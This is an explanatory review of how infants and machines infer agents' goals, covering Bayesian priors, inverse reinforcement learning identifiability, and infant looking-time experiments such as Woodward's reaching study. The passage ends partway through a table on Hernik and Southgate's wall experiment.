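# Innate Expectations About Agents and Machine Goal Inference

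## Why inferring a goal requires prior assumptions

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. An agent here is anything whose behaviour is explained by the goals it pursues, whether a person, an animal, an animated shape or a machine. Adults infer goals all day without noticing. Infants seem to do it before they can speak, and computer scientists have tried for decades to build machines that can.

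Many goals fit the same movements. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs in the opposite direction. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, she may be rushing to her next errand after finishing one that nobody saw, or she may just be erratic. Her movements fit all three explanations, and a sharper recording of them would too. Baker and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed", meaning that the evidence alone does not determine an answer.

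An observer therefore needs something besides the movements to infer a goal. Machine-learning researchers call this an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. Any learner that generalizes has one, and it can come from biology, past experience or an engineer's design choices. An innate expectation is narrower, because the learner did not acquire it from experience of the things it is about. It may appear at birth or only later, as teeth do, so an expectation that appears at six months could be innate or learned.

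Developmental psychologists attribute to infants several expectations that could serve as the prior assumptions needed to infer a goal. Infants seem to distinguish agents from mere objects. They seem to expect that an agent that keeps going to one object wants that object rather than its location (the object-goal expectation). They may accept that different agents want different things. They also seem to expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means its surroundings allow (the efficiency expectation).

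### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule shows where such expectations enter. For each goal the agent might have,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of the goal given the actions, which is what the observer wants to know. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for every candidate goal and rescales the results to add up to one. Baker and colleagues also include the environment in every term, since the same walk means different things in an open field and in a maze.

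The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable an agent's actions would be if it had a particular goal. To estimate it, an observer needs a theory of how agents behave, including some grasp of which moves the surroundings permit, how much effort each move takes, and how reliably agents choose the better ones. Baker and colleagues assume that agents plan approximately rationally, with some noise. The expectation that agents act efficiently is part of such a theory. An observer with no idea how goals lead to actions would find every action equally likely under every goal, and so would learn nothing about what the agent wants by watching it.

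The prior, P(goal), requires a list of candidate goals and a weight for each, fixed before the agent moves. The object-goal expectation enters the prior as extra weight on goals that concern objects. In one recent model, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a goal's weight falls in proportion to the length of the shortest plan for reaching it, so nearby goals start out more probable. The choice of which goals to list matters as much as the weights, because a goal left off the list has a prior of zero and stays at zero whatever the agent does. An observer of the running woman who considers only single, unchanging destinations can only conclude that she pursues hers erratically, while an observer whose list includes changes of mind and intermediate errands has better explanations.

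### The ball and the bear

A small example shows how much a prediction can depend on the prior. It follows a task from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of animated grid-world tasks that *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) used to test both. Suppose a ball lies on the left and a toy bear on the right, and an agent goes to the ball eight times out of eight. Then the ball and the bear swap places. Where will the agent go?

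"It wants the ball" and "it wants the left side" fit the eight trials equally well. If the observer starts out ignorant of how reliably the agent pursues its goal, Laplace's rule, a standard way of predicting from past successes, gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for another success after s successes in n trials. After eight successes in eight trials, that is 9/10. So the ball hypothesis gives a probability of 9/10 that the agent will cross to the ball in its new place, and the side hypothesis gives the same probability that it will go left again, where the bear now lies.

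An observer who began with even odds between the hypotheses averages their predictions and gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is no better than chance even after eight consistent trials. An observer who began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of object goals gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

More trials of the same kind cannot help distinguish the hypotheses, because each trial is equally probable under both and so leaves the odds between them unchanged. Ninety more trips to the ball on the left would make each hypothesis's prediction more certain, which would raise the second observer's figure towards a ceiling of 0.9 but leave the first observer's at 0.5. A single trial after the swap would change the odds between the hypotheses.

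| Prior odds, ball to left side | Probability of the ball after 8 trials | After 98 trials | Odds if the agent then goes to the ball (swap after 8 trials) | Odds if it goes left, to the bear (swap after 8 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 81 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The bottom right cell shows the disadvantage of a bias. If the agent wanted the left side, the trial leaves the biased observer undecided, when it would have nearly convinced the unbiased one. But a second trip to the left, with the objects still swapped, moves the biased observer to 5 to 1 in favour of the side.

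Giving every hypothesis equal odds is not a neutral starting point either, because the observer has already chosen which hypotheses to list. The same eight trials also fit "it wants the round thing", "it wants whatever it touched first" and "it repeats its last movement".

### Two senses of "tractable"

Researchers who say that prior assumptions make goal inference tractable may mean that the assumptions allow the data to single out a goal, or that they allow an observer to do the computation in reasonable time.

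If the data fit several goals equally well, even unlimited computing power cannot single one out. The mathematics of this problem comes mostly from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function is a numerical score for what the agent finds good or bad. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why infinitely many reward functions may fit what an agent does. First, a reward function that scores everything the same is consistent with any behaviour. Second, doubling every score leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Third, the same action may be best for agents with quite different wants. For example, an agent that reaches for a ball on the left may want the ball, or may want whatever is on the left.

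*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For any policy, the rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation, and any long-run values assigned to those situations, some reward function produces exactly that policy and those values. Watching one agent in one environment therefore cannot determine its goal, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for behaviour in a single task. The reward function can become determined up to an added constant if the observer sees agents that discount the future at different rates, or that act in environments where the same actions have different effects. Swapping the ball and the bear is a small-scale example of such variation.

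How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred goal is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the reward functions that fit the observations may lead to the same outcome in a given application. An observer who only has to predict the ninth trial, with the ball still on the left, doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true.

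Goal inference is computationally demanding because the observer has to work out how an agent would pursue each candidate goal, and planning is hard even for a single goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduces the computation by assuming that agents plan only a little at a time, so the observer can extend a supposed plan as each new action arrives. A long list of candidate goals is still a problem. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of goals, which can be very large. For example, nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) uses complexity theory, in which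 goal inference in its general form is NP-hard. No known method for NP-hard problems stays fast as the problem grows, so the speed of human inference needs explaining.

People appear to infer goals by considering only a few possibilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 100 adults watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess which word the person was spelling. Their model proposes a few words that the letters so far suggest, then discards any word that would make the stacker's moves wasteful. An "i" on top of "nk" suggests "pink", but if the stacker next puts a "t" on the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely because the stacker would have to take the "t" off again to spell it. The model's guesses overlapped with people's by 0.33 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them against the moves scored 0.30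 to 0.32. The differences are small, but the version that kept only two candidate words matched people most closely.

Either problem can occur without the other. With the ball and the bear, there are only two hypotheses and the arithmetic takes a minute, yet the eight trials cannot decide between them. With the blocks, the finished tower identifies the word, but finding it requires searching the dictionary. An expectation about agents can help with the first problem by making some goals more probable in advance, and with the second by shortening the list of goals to consider, though the shorter list may leave out the right one.

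### What longer looking can and cannot show

Infants cannot report their prior odds, so psychologists look for signs of surprise. In *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) therefore define goal attribution in infants by its result, an expectation or prediction about the target and nature of someone's action.

Researchers usually test infants' expectations with the violation-of-expectation method. The infant first watches familiarization trials, which show how an agent behaves. The infant then sees two test outcomes, one that fits the expectation under study and one that breaks it, and the researcher times how long the infant looks at each. If the infant looks longer at the outcome that breaks the expectation, researchers take this as evidence that the infant held it. Researchers can also run a computer model on the same scenes and compare its prediction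 errors for the two outcomes.

The example of the ball and the bear shows why this can work. A common measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of an event's probability. After the ball and the bear swap places, the observer with even odds is equally surprised by either outcome (1 bit). The observer with 9 to 1 odds is mildly surprised by a trip to the ball (0.3 bits) and much more surprised by a trip to the bear (2.5 bits). Since the eight opening trials favoured neither hypothesis, the difference between the observers comes entirely from their priors. The design also guards against one confound. The agent takes a new path to the ball and its old path to the bear, so an infant who was only drawn to new paths would look longer at the trip to the ball.

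An infant who had noticed only that the agent was touching a different toy would also look longer at the trip to the bear. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, defend the method, which Renée Baillargeon helped to invent in the 1980s, but they hold that longer looking is never sufficient evidence. Researchers also need control conditions that keep the suspected distraction and remove the violation. In one study they discuss, 9-month-olds looked longer when a person gave both of two items to one puppet than when she gave one to each. The infants might just have preferred uneven displays, but the difference disappeared when the puppets neither moved nor talked. They could also have expected similar individuals to own similar amounts, but they looked equally long at both outcomes when the person merely lifted covers from items that were already in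 place. The remaining explanation is an expectation about how people share things out.

When infants don't look longer at an unexpected event, the result is harder to interpret. In another study, 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor pretended to fill one cup and then pretended to drink from the other. When shoes replaced the cups, they looked longer only after a familiarization trial in which the actor "drank" from a shoe. Apparently they could already follow pretence, but the shoes had given them too much to take in. Occasionally infants even look longer at the event they expect. Twelve-month-olds preferred watching one character hit a member of its own group three times to watching a harmless event, but when there were six blows, they preferred the harmless event. Margoni and colleagues tentatively suggest that the longer attack was upsetting as well as surprising. They also grant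 that looking times typically provide little evidence of how infants acquired an expectation, so the method can reveal an inductive bias without showing that it is innate.

In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) argues that infant psychology should give up the method. He argues that simple preference tests support conclusions that go little beyond the measurement, such as that an infant who looks more at one picture can tell it from the other. The violation-of-expectation method needs many further assumptions about which features of a scene infants notice and how they interpret them. His example is a well-known study of false belief in which boxes move by themselves and a toy slice of watermelon travels from one box to another. The study's conclusion holds only if 15-month-olds ignore these odd events and keep track of what the actor could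 see.

The best quantitative evidence on the dispute comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. It measured how much longer infants looked at unexpected events than at expected ones and, in the same studies, how much longer they looked at an expected but visually new event than at the last opening scene. The effects were similar in size, at 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter more looking in each case. But the same factors did not predict both effects, which suggests that surprise is not just a response to visual novelty. Infants who tired of the opening scenes faster looked longer at visually new events but not at unexpected ones. One test for publication bias found signs that weak results were missing, and another found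 none. Corrected estimates of the surprise effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.23.

That is good evidence against the claim that looking-time results are all noise or all reactions to novelty. It does not answer Paulus's main complaint, because a real surprise effect does not show what the infant expected. The complaint has more force against experiments with sliding boxes than against those with an agent, two toys and a bare floor. Separately, the effect is small enough that a single experiment with two dozen infants can easily miss it.

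### Three accounts of what infants know

Psychologists disagree about what lies behind these expectations, and Stojnić and colleagues distinguish three accounts. Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants have a unified core system of abstract concepts: agents cause things to happen, have goals, act efficiently and perceive their surroundings. Baillargeon holds that infants reason early about mental states and expect agents to act efficiently given those states. Eight trips to the ball should then suggest a preference only if the agent knew that the bear was there. Amanda Woodward, whose 1998 reaching experiment is the model for the ball and the bear, traces infants' knowledge to separate achievements rooted in their own actions. On her account, infants who cannot yet reach for and grasp objects, usually at about three months old, should have little reason to start with odds of 9 to 1. The evidence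 that Robson and Kuhlmeier review is mixed. Practice at grasping changes what infants expect of other people's reaches, but infants also attribute goals to agents whose movements they could never have made themselves.

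## What infants treat as an agent

Before infants can work out what something wants, they need some way to tell moving things that have goals, such as a crawling beetle, from those that don't, such as a rolling ball. Psychologists have proposed several cues that infants might use. They disagree about whether infants need these cues or can recognize an agent just by seeing it take a sensible route to an end.

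### Candidate cues

*The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) sorts most of the proposed cues into three groups. Human features include a face, eyes, hands and the way a body moves. Self-propulsion means that a thing starts, turns or speeds up without being pushed. Context-sensitive behaviour includes going around obstacles and reaching the same end by different paths (equifinal variation). Other researchers add contingency, which means responding to what someone else does, as people do in conversation.

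From very early on, infants expect different things of objects that move by themselves. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes work by Luo and colleagues in which 5-month-olds saw a box move either by itself or only when a hand pushed it. The infants were surprised when the inert box reversed direction, stayed still when something hit it, or hung in mid-air, but not when the self-moving box did. These are expectations about physics, though, and an object can have its own source of power without having goals.

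Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested whether infants attribute goals to a self-propelled box. Five-month-olds watched the box repeatedly approach one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the infants looked longer when the box approached the other object. At the time, researchers had not found infants younger than five months attributing goals even to people. The result counts against the view that infants first learn about human goals and only later extend the idea to other things. Luo and Baillargeon conclude that infants attribute goals to any entity they identify as an agent.

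Self-propulsion is not always enough for infants to attribute a goal to an object. Biro and colleagues describe a study by Kamewari and others in which 6.5-month-olds watched a person, a humanoid robot or a self-propelled box move around an obstacle to a target. The infants attributed a goal to the person and the robot but not to the box. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, repeated the box condition, changing only the box's path so that it sometimes passed the obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Infants of the same age now attributed a goal to it. Csibra concludes that variability is the most important behavioural cue for identifying an agent. This evidence is weaker than a direct test of varied against unvaried paths would be, because the comparison is between two studies and the first box result was null. Robson and Kuhlmeier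 cite a similar positive result with 3-month-olds, who also saw an unfamiliar, non-human agent take efficient and varied routes.

*Whose gaze will infants follow* (Johnson, Slaughter and Carey, 1998) compared how faces and contingent responses affect where infants look. The researchers sat 83 infants aged 12 months opposite either an adult stranger or a brown, furry object the size of a dog. The object had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants and no face for others. For some, it beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as often, but on a schedule copied from another infant's session. After a minute the person or object turned 45 degrees to one side. The researchers counted how many times the infant looked in that direction and subtracted the looks in the other direction.

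| What the infant faced | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 1.18 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | −0.46 (no different from chance) |

Either a face or contingent behavior was enough for infants to follow the object's turn, and having both added little. The last object, which had neither, also turned by itself and had the same lopsided body as the others, so self-generated movement and an asymmetric shape were not enough. In a separate study, adults who watched the object said things like "it was looking around the room" in exactly the three object conditions that had worked with infants. But following a gaze is not the same as attributing a goal, and Johnson and colleagues leave open what the infants thought lay behind the turn. Beier and Carey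 (2013) conclude that infants use one mechanism for things that respond contingently to them and another for things they see responding to somebody else.

Young infants can treat a human body as an agent even when it moves in a way no real body could. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008), in *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, showed 6- to 8-month-olds a hand reaching for an object. In one version, the hand moved other objects out of the way unnecessarily. In another, the arm bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. Infants looked longer at the unnecessary action than at the impossible one. Southgate and colleagues infer that the notion of a goal is unlikely to come directly from infants' own experience. *Infants Visual Recognition of Pincer Grip Emerges Between 9 and 12 Months* mentions another explanation, that infants of this age may not notice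 how an elbow bends. In that case, the study shows that infants care about efficiency, but not that efficiency outweighs their knowledge of bodies.

### Goals without agency cues

All these experiments gave infants at least one cue that they were watching an agent. In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) tried to remove self-propulsion and human features, leaving only efficient behaviour. Infants aged 9 and 12 months watched an animated ball fly in from beyond the edge of the screen, so they could not see what had set it moving. It followed the arc of a thrown ball, passed just over a column and landed against a target. The height of the arc changed with the height of the column, which varied from trial to trial.

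Once the column disappeared, infants looked longer when the ball repeated its familiar arc than when it took a new, straight path to the target. They seem to have treated reaching the target as the ball's goal, and so expected the shorter route once it was open. In a control condition, the arc's height also varied with the height of a rectangle, but the rectangle hung in the air and left the straight path free. These infants showed no expectation either way, so the ball's adjustments mattered only when they were necessary to reach the target.

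Perhaps the infants assumed that any object whose start is hidden moves by itself. To test this, Biro and colleagues showed 42 infants aged 12 months a similar scene in which a second circle visibly knocked the first one into its arc. The infants still looked longer at the old arc after the column had gone. This experiment had no control group of its own to rule out a preference for watching arcs. The infants might also have attributed the aim to the circle that did the knocking, much as adults attribute a ball's aim to its thrower. However, *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects* reports a similar result. Its 48 infants reacted alike whether a circle launched itself towards a toy or was launched by a rod.

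Biro and colleagues then removed the adjustments as well. They showed 83 infants aged 12 months a small circle that travelled straight to a large one with nothing in between, which could be a purposeful approach or a simple roll. The small circle always moved after another circle bumped into it. For half the infants, it moved immediately. For the others, it paused for half a second first, which made it look self-propelled. The infants then saw three events: the small circle jumped over a new obstacle, bumped into the obstacle, or hopped over empty space.

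The infants who had seen the billiard-ball version looked equally long at all three. Those who had seen the half-second delay looked longer at the pointless hop. Biro and colleagues had expected these infants to find the bump surprising too, and they suggest that the infants had two possible goals in mind, reaching the large circle or getting away from the one that had touched it. Bumping into the obstacle would fit the second. They cite a correlation of 0.83 as evidence that individual infants accepted both goals. But both correlated scores were differences from the same infant's looking time at the hop, and that shared term alone could produce a correlation of about 0.5. The evidence that the delay changed what the infants expected is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

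### Do the cues have to come first?

Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) hold that infants must identify unfamiliar things as agents before they can make sense of how those things interact. On this view, cues such as self-propulsion and contingency determine whether infants reason about goals. Csibra and colleagues, by contrast, hold that infants will attribute a goal to anything that acts efficiently to reach some end. Biro and colleagues add that infants then learn that goals, a human appearance and self-propulsion usually go together.

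The ball whose start was hidden is hard to explain on the cue-first view, and the circle that another circle launched is harder. Defenders of the view can reply that infants assume self-propulsion until they see otherwise, or that the launcher was the agent, but they need a different reply for each experiment. They can better explain why infants who see plenty of agency cues sometimes form no particular expectation, because an infant can recognize an agent without knowing what it wants. Luo and Baillargeon made this argument about a condition in which the self-propelled box at first had only one object to approach. When a second object appeared, the infants showed no expectation about which one the box would choose because, on this account, they had no evidence of which it preferred.

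Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, tested that argument with 32 infants. A red block repeatedly approached the only object on the screen. Half the infants saw it go around a wall, and the others saw it take the same roundabout path with no wall. A second object then appeared. In the wall group, 12 of 16 infants looked longer when the block went to the new object, compared with 7 of 16 in the other group. Both groups had the same information about the block's preferences, so a missing preference cannot be the whole explanation. Seeing the block take an efficient detour seems to have led infants to attribute a goal to it.

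Some results are hard for the behaviour-first view to explain. A motionless face was enough to make 12-month-olds follow an object's turn, although the object had done nothing efficient. The half-second delay mattered although the circle's path was the same. Learned associations could explain both results at 12 months, but they are a less convincing explanation for the result with a self-propelled box at 5 months. Hernik and Southgate suggest that going to one object and passing over another may itself be evidence of a goal, which would explain the result with the box. Yet they also varied the width of their wall because earlier studies had found that infants need varied paths when the agent is not human. Infants therefore seem to need less evidence to attribute a goal to a hand than to a block.

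Under Bayes' rule, a face or a self-started movement can raise the prior probability that something is an agent, and its later behaviour can raise or lower that probability. A strict cue-first view amounts to a prior of zero for anything without the cues, and the launched circle is evidence against that. The half-second delay conflicts with the view that cues don't matter. The results best fit the milder position that cues change the probability without settling the question. Biro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but leave open whether infants learn the link between self-propulsion and goals or are born with it.

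### Comparing an agent with a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the question into a calculation that compares two ways of describing the same system. A device description is a rule that maps the system's past inputs and actions to its next action. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action towards it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A program that plays the board game Go is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short, while the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

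Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The comparison takes four steps.

1. List the device rules. Each rule gives the next move from the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the move it made last. With 24 such combinations and four possible moves, there are 4^24 fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. Orseau and colleagues also allow for rules that the triangle follows only some of the time.
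2. List the agents. There are four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal the observer works out the best move from every position, and allows for an unknown rate of mistakes.
3. Work out how probable the observed path is under each description, and average within each list. Call the averages D for devices and A for agents. Averaging over many rules penalizes the device list for its flexibility, since most of the rules predict some other path.
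4. Give the two lists equal prior odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithms of A and D, so a smaller number means a better explanation. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the numbers are 11.31 for agents and 18.16 for devices. The difference is 6.85, so the odds that the triangle is an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1.

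| Path | Agent | Device | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 11.31 | 18.16 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 72.04 | 83.53 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| In circles for 25 steps | 37.48 | 18.01 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 144.11 | 141.64 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The wasteful path still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would probably not have reached it. Equifinal variation, in which different paths lead to the same end, should also suggest an agent for a similar reason. If a box passes an obstacle on either side and always ends at the same target, one goal explains every trip, while a mechanical rule needs extra conditions. However, Orseau and colleagues did not compare their model with infants or adults.

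As with the running woman, the answer depends on which possibilities the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. An observer who assumed a single fixed goal favoured the device description by odds of about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the observer favoured the agent description of the same path, by even longer odds.

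In a later definition by Kenton and colleagues, agents are systems that would change their policy if they knew that their actions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition. Watching a ball take a single path cannot show whether it is an agent in this sense. Removing the column from its path comes closer to a test, because a ball with a goal should then change its route.

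### What a gate saves a machine, and what it costs

A machine that infers goals could first test which moving things to treat as agents. A street scene contains leaves, shadows and rolling litter as well as people, and the test would save the computation needed to model planning for everything that fails it. It would also keep the machine from attributing goals to things blown by the wind.

Orseau and colleagues' calculation does not provide this saving by itself, because the machine has to plan for all the goals before it can compute A. A gate that takes little computation has to rely on something quick to detect, such as a face or a self-started movement. Biro and colleagues point out the same trade-off in people. We can see what an animal looks like faster than we can watch how it behaves, but a creature that looks like a piece of branch will fool us until it runs away.

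If the gate classifies something without goals as an agent, the machine wastes computation and makes bad predictions. It may predict that a rolling ball will steer around a box. If the gate fails to recognize a real agent, the machine may predict that a person will walk into a newly closed door because the person walked that way before. This second error is permanent if the gate sets the prior probability of agency to zero.

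If a gate only lowers the prior, later evidence can correct a mistake. Suppose a machine gives an odd-looking object a 1% chance of being an agent, and the object then goes straight to a balloon, as the triangle did. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 940 gives odds of about 9.5 to 1 that it is an agent. However, the machine must keep doing some goal inference for things that probably have no goals.

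## Whether goals are tied to objects and to particular agents

Suppose a hand reaches several times for a ball that lies to the left of a toy bear. An observer may form any of three expectations about the next reach. An object-goal expectation is that the hand will go to the ball again, wherever the ball is. A place expectation is that the hand will go to the left again, whatever lies there. A movement expectation is that the arm will follow the same path.

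If the toys change places, only a hand reaching for the ball should cross to the right. Swapping the toys therefore tests the object-goal expectation, but it does not distinguish a place expectation from a movement expectation. To do that, a researcher would also have to change where the hand starts.

| What the hand does after the swap | Observer expects the object | Observer expects the place | Observer expects the movement |
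|---|---|---|---|
| Takes its old path to the left and grasps the bear | Surprise | No surprise | No surprise |
| Takes a new path to the right and grasps the ball | No surprise | Surprise | Surprise |
| Starts from a new position, goes to the left and grasps the bear | Surprise | No surprise | Surprise |

Adults judge whether someone's goal is an object or a place partly by the kind of action. As Woo (2023) notes in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, we assume that someone who reaches for an object and grasps it wants that object. Someone who walks across a room may only want to get to the other side.

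### Woodward's reaching experiment

In 1998 Amanda Woodward tested whether infants expect a hand to keep to its object. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, and Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, describe her procedure:

1. The infant faces a stage with a bear and a ball side by side. A hand comes in from the right, grasps one toy and stays still for as long as the infant looks.
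2. The hand repeats this until the infant loses interest, up to 14 times. Psychologists call this habituation. A common criterion is that looking over three trials in a row has fallen to half of what it was over the first three.
3. A screen hides the stage while the toys change places.
4. The infant sees two test events, three times each. In one, the hand takes its old path and grasps the other toy. In the other, it takes a new path and grasps the same toy as before.

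Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, even though it followed the familiar path. Woodward found the same pattern at 6 months and a weaker one at 5 months. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things, look equally long at both events.

To test whether infants simply remember which toy something touched, Woodward showed other 9-month-olds a rod about the size of an arm, which touched the toy in place of the hand. They did not look longer when the rod touched the other toy. Six-month-olds likewise showed no effect when a mechanical claw closed on the toy. A further study found that the change in the toy's appearance when a hand covers part of it did not explain the result.

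The results with the rod and the claw rule out the possibility that infants simply associate a toy with whatever touches it. Woodward went further and concluded that infants first attribute goals to familiar human actions and only gradually extend the idea to others. But 5-month-olds attributed a goal to a self-propelled box, which is evidence against that conclusion. Király and colleagues point out that the claw came in from out of sight, always took the same path and had no visible effect on the toy. The same was true of the hand, but infants have seen hands do many other things outside the experiment.

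Woodward had found that infants attributed no goal to a hand that dropped onto a toy back first. Király and colleagues tested their explanation by giving this action a conspicuous effect on the toy, and young infants then did attribute a goal to it. In another study, however, 6-month-olds showed no sign of attributing a goal to the claw even when it carried the toy to a new place. *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, by Guajardo and Woodward, found that surface appearance also matters, since 7- and 12-month-olds associated a bare hand with the toy it grasped but did not do so for a gloved hand.

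Király and colleagues also question what infants expect of the bare hand. People usually grasp things in order to move them, so infants may have been waiting for the hand to carry the ball somewhere else, and seeing it hold the ball in a new place met that expectation. On this account, the ball still matters, but the goal is to move it, not just hold it. The explanation does not work for the self-propelled box, which never picked anything up.

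### A kind of object or one particular object

"It wants the ball" could mean this very ball, any ball that looks like it, or any ball at all. In *Will any doll do?*, Spaepen and Spelke (2007) ran six experiments to test how broadly 12-month-olds interpret such goals. In one comparison, infants watched a person reach repeatedly for an orange truck and not for a black doll. When a red truck and a white doll replaced these toys, the infants extended the goal to the new truck and expected the person to reach for it.

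An observer can usually assume that a person wants a kind of object rather than one particular object. Someone who drinks from one glass of water will drink from another. The assumption fails for a child who wants her own worn doll back and refuses a new one of the same kind.

### A failure to repeat the result

Many laboratories have replicated Woodward's result, including with pointing, lifting and non-human agents, but Sirois and colleagues did not replicate it with 30 nine-month-old infants. They criticized the original test because the new toy was always in the old place and the old toy was always in the new place. They therefore showed every infant all four combinations of toy and place on video, once each.

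If infants tie the hand's goal to the toy, they should look longer whenever the hand grasps the other toy, whichever side it is on. In fact, they looked about equally long at everything. Leaving out five infants who never met the habituation criterion, the averages were:

| | Familiar path | New path |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar toy | 5.5 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| New toy | 5.7 seconds | 5.8 seconds |

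The table also gives reason to doubt that the test was sensitive enough. The infants had watched the familiar event about a dozen times, yet they looked only 0.3 seconds longer at an event with both a new toy and a new path. If looking times barely changed for a completely new event, they would probably not reveal a subtler effect. Sirois and colleagues argue that the test was sensitive enough because looking did not fall significantly over the four test trials. Their procedure also differed from Woodward's in that the hand started between the toys and infants saw each test event once instead of three times.

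The infants' eye movements are harder to dismiss. In the first second of the hand's movement, they tended to look at the place it had reached for before. Sirois and colleagues cite a multi-laboratory study in which infants also seemed to anticipate an agent's path rather than its goal. One of its experiments directly replicated an earlier study that had found the opposite. Infants may first look for the hand in its usual place and still be surprised when it takes the wrong toy. If so, they do expect the hand to reach for the same object, but that expectation is too weak to control their first glance.

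Sirois and colleagues also gave seven teams the recordings of the infants' pupils, which widen with mental effort. Two teams found nothing significant, and the other five each found different patterns.

### When only one toy is present

Woodward's effect tends to vanish when the opening scenes contain only one object and the second appears at the test. Luo and Baillargeon first found this with their self-propelled box. According to Hernik and Southgate, other researchers then found it at ages from 3.5 to 12.5 months, with people as well as other agents. These results are unexpected if infants think that an agent wants whatever it keeps approaching, because they should then not need to see a second object in the opening scenes.

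The effect can disappear even when infants see two toys throughout. Yun (2012), in *Infants' Understanding of Others' Behaviors*, describes an experiment by Luo and Baillargeon in which a person reached for one of two toys, each behind a screen. When both screens were transparent, 12.5-month-olds expected her to choose the same toy again. When one screen was opaque and hid the other toy from her, she could not choose between the two, and the infants had no expectation about which she would choose next.

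Simple arithmetic supports Luo and Baillargeon's view that an agent with only one option shows no preference. An agent that goes to a ball eight times may want the ball, or it may want any toy and pick at random. If a bear is also available, an agent picking at random would go to the ball all eight times with a probability of (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256, so the eight trips favour the first hypothesis by 256 to 1. If only the ball is available, both kinds of agent must go to it, so the trips favour neither hypothesis.

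Hernik and Southgate object that such caution would make goals almost useless for prediction. If one person is chasing another and they run into a crowd, an observer would have to stop expecting the chase to continue until she knew how the pursuer felt about everyone in the crowd. Hernik and Southgate also note that the usual comparison changes two things. When the opening scenes show only one toy, infants see no choice in those scenes, and at the test they don't know the agent's current preferences. Infants might fail because they never attributed a goal, or because they attributed one and don't know whether it still holds.

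Their experiment with the red block separates these explanations. None of the infants knew the block's preferences, but one group had seen a wall make the block's detour necessary and the other had not. A third group of 16 infants saw the same detour around a wall too short to require it, to check whether infants had treated the wall as a second object that the block was passing over.

| Opening scenes | Looking when the block goes to the new object | Looking when it goes to the old one | Infants who looked longer at the new-object event |
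|---|---|---|---|
| The wall makes the detour necessary | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 12 of 16 |
| No wall | 5.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 7 of 16 |
| The wall is too short to require the detour | 7.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 8 of 16 |

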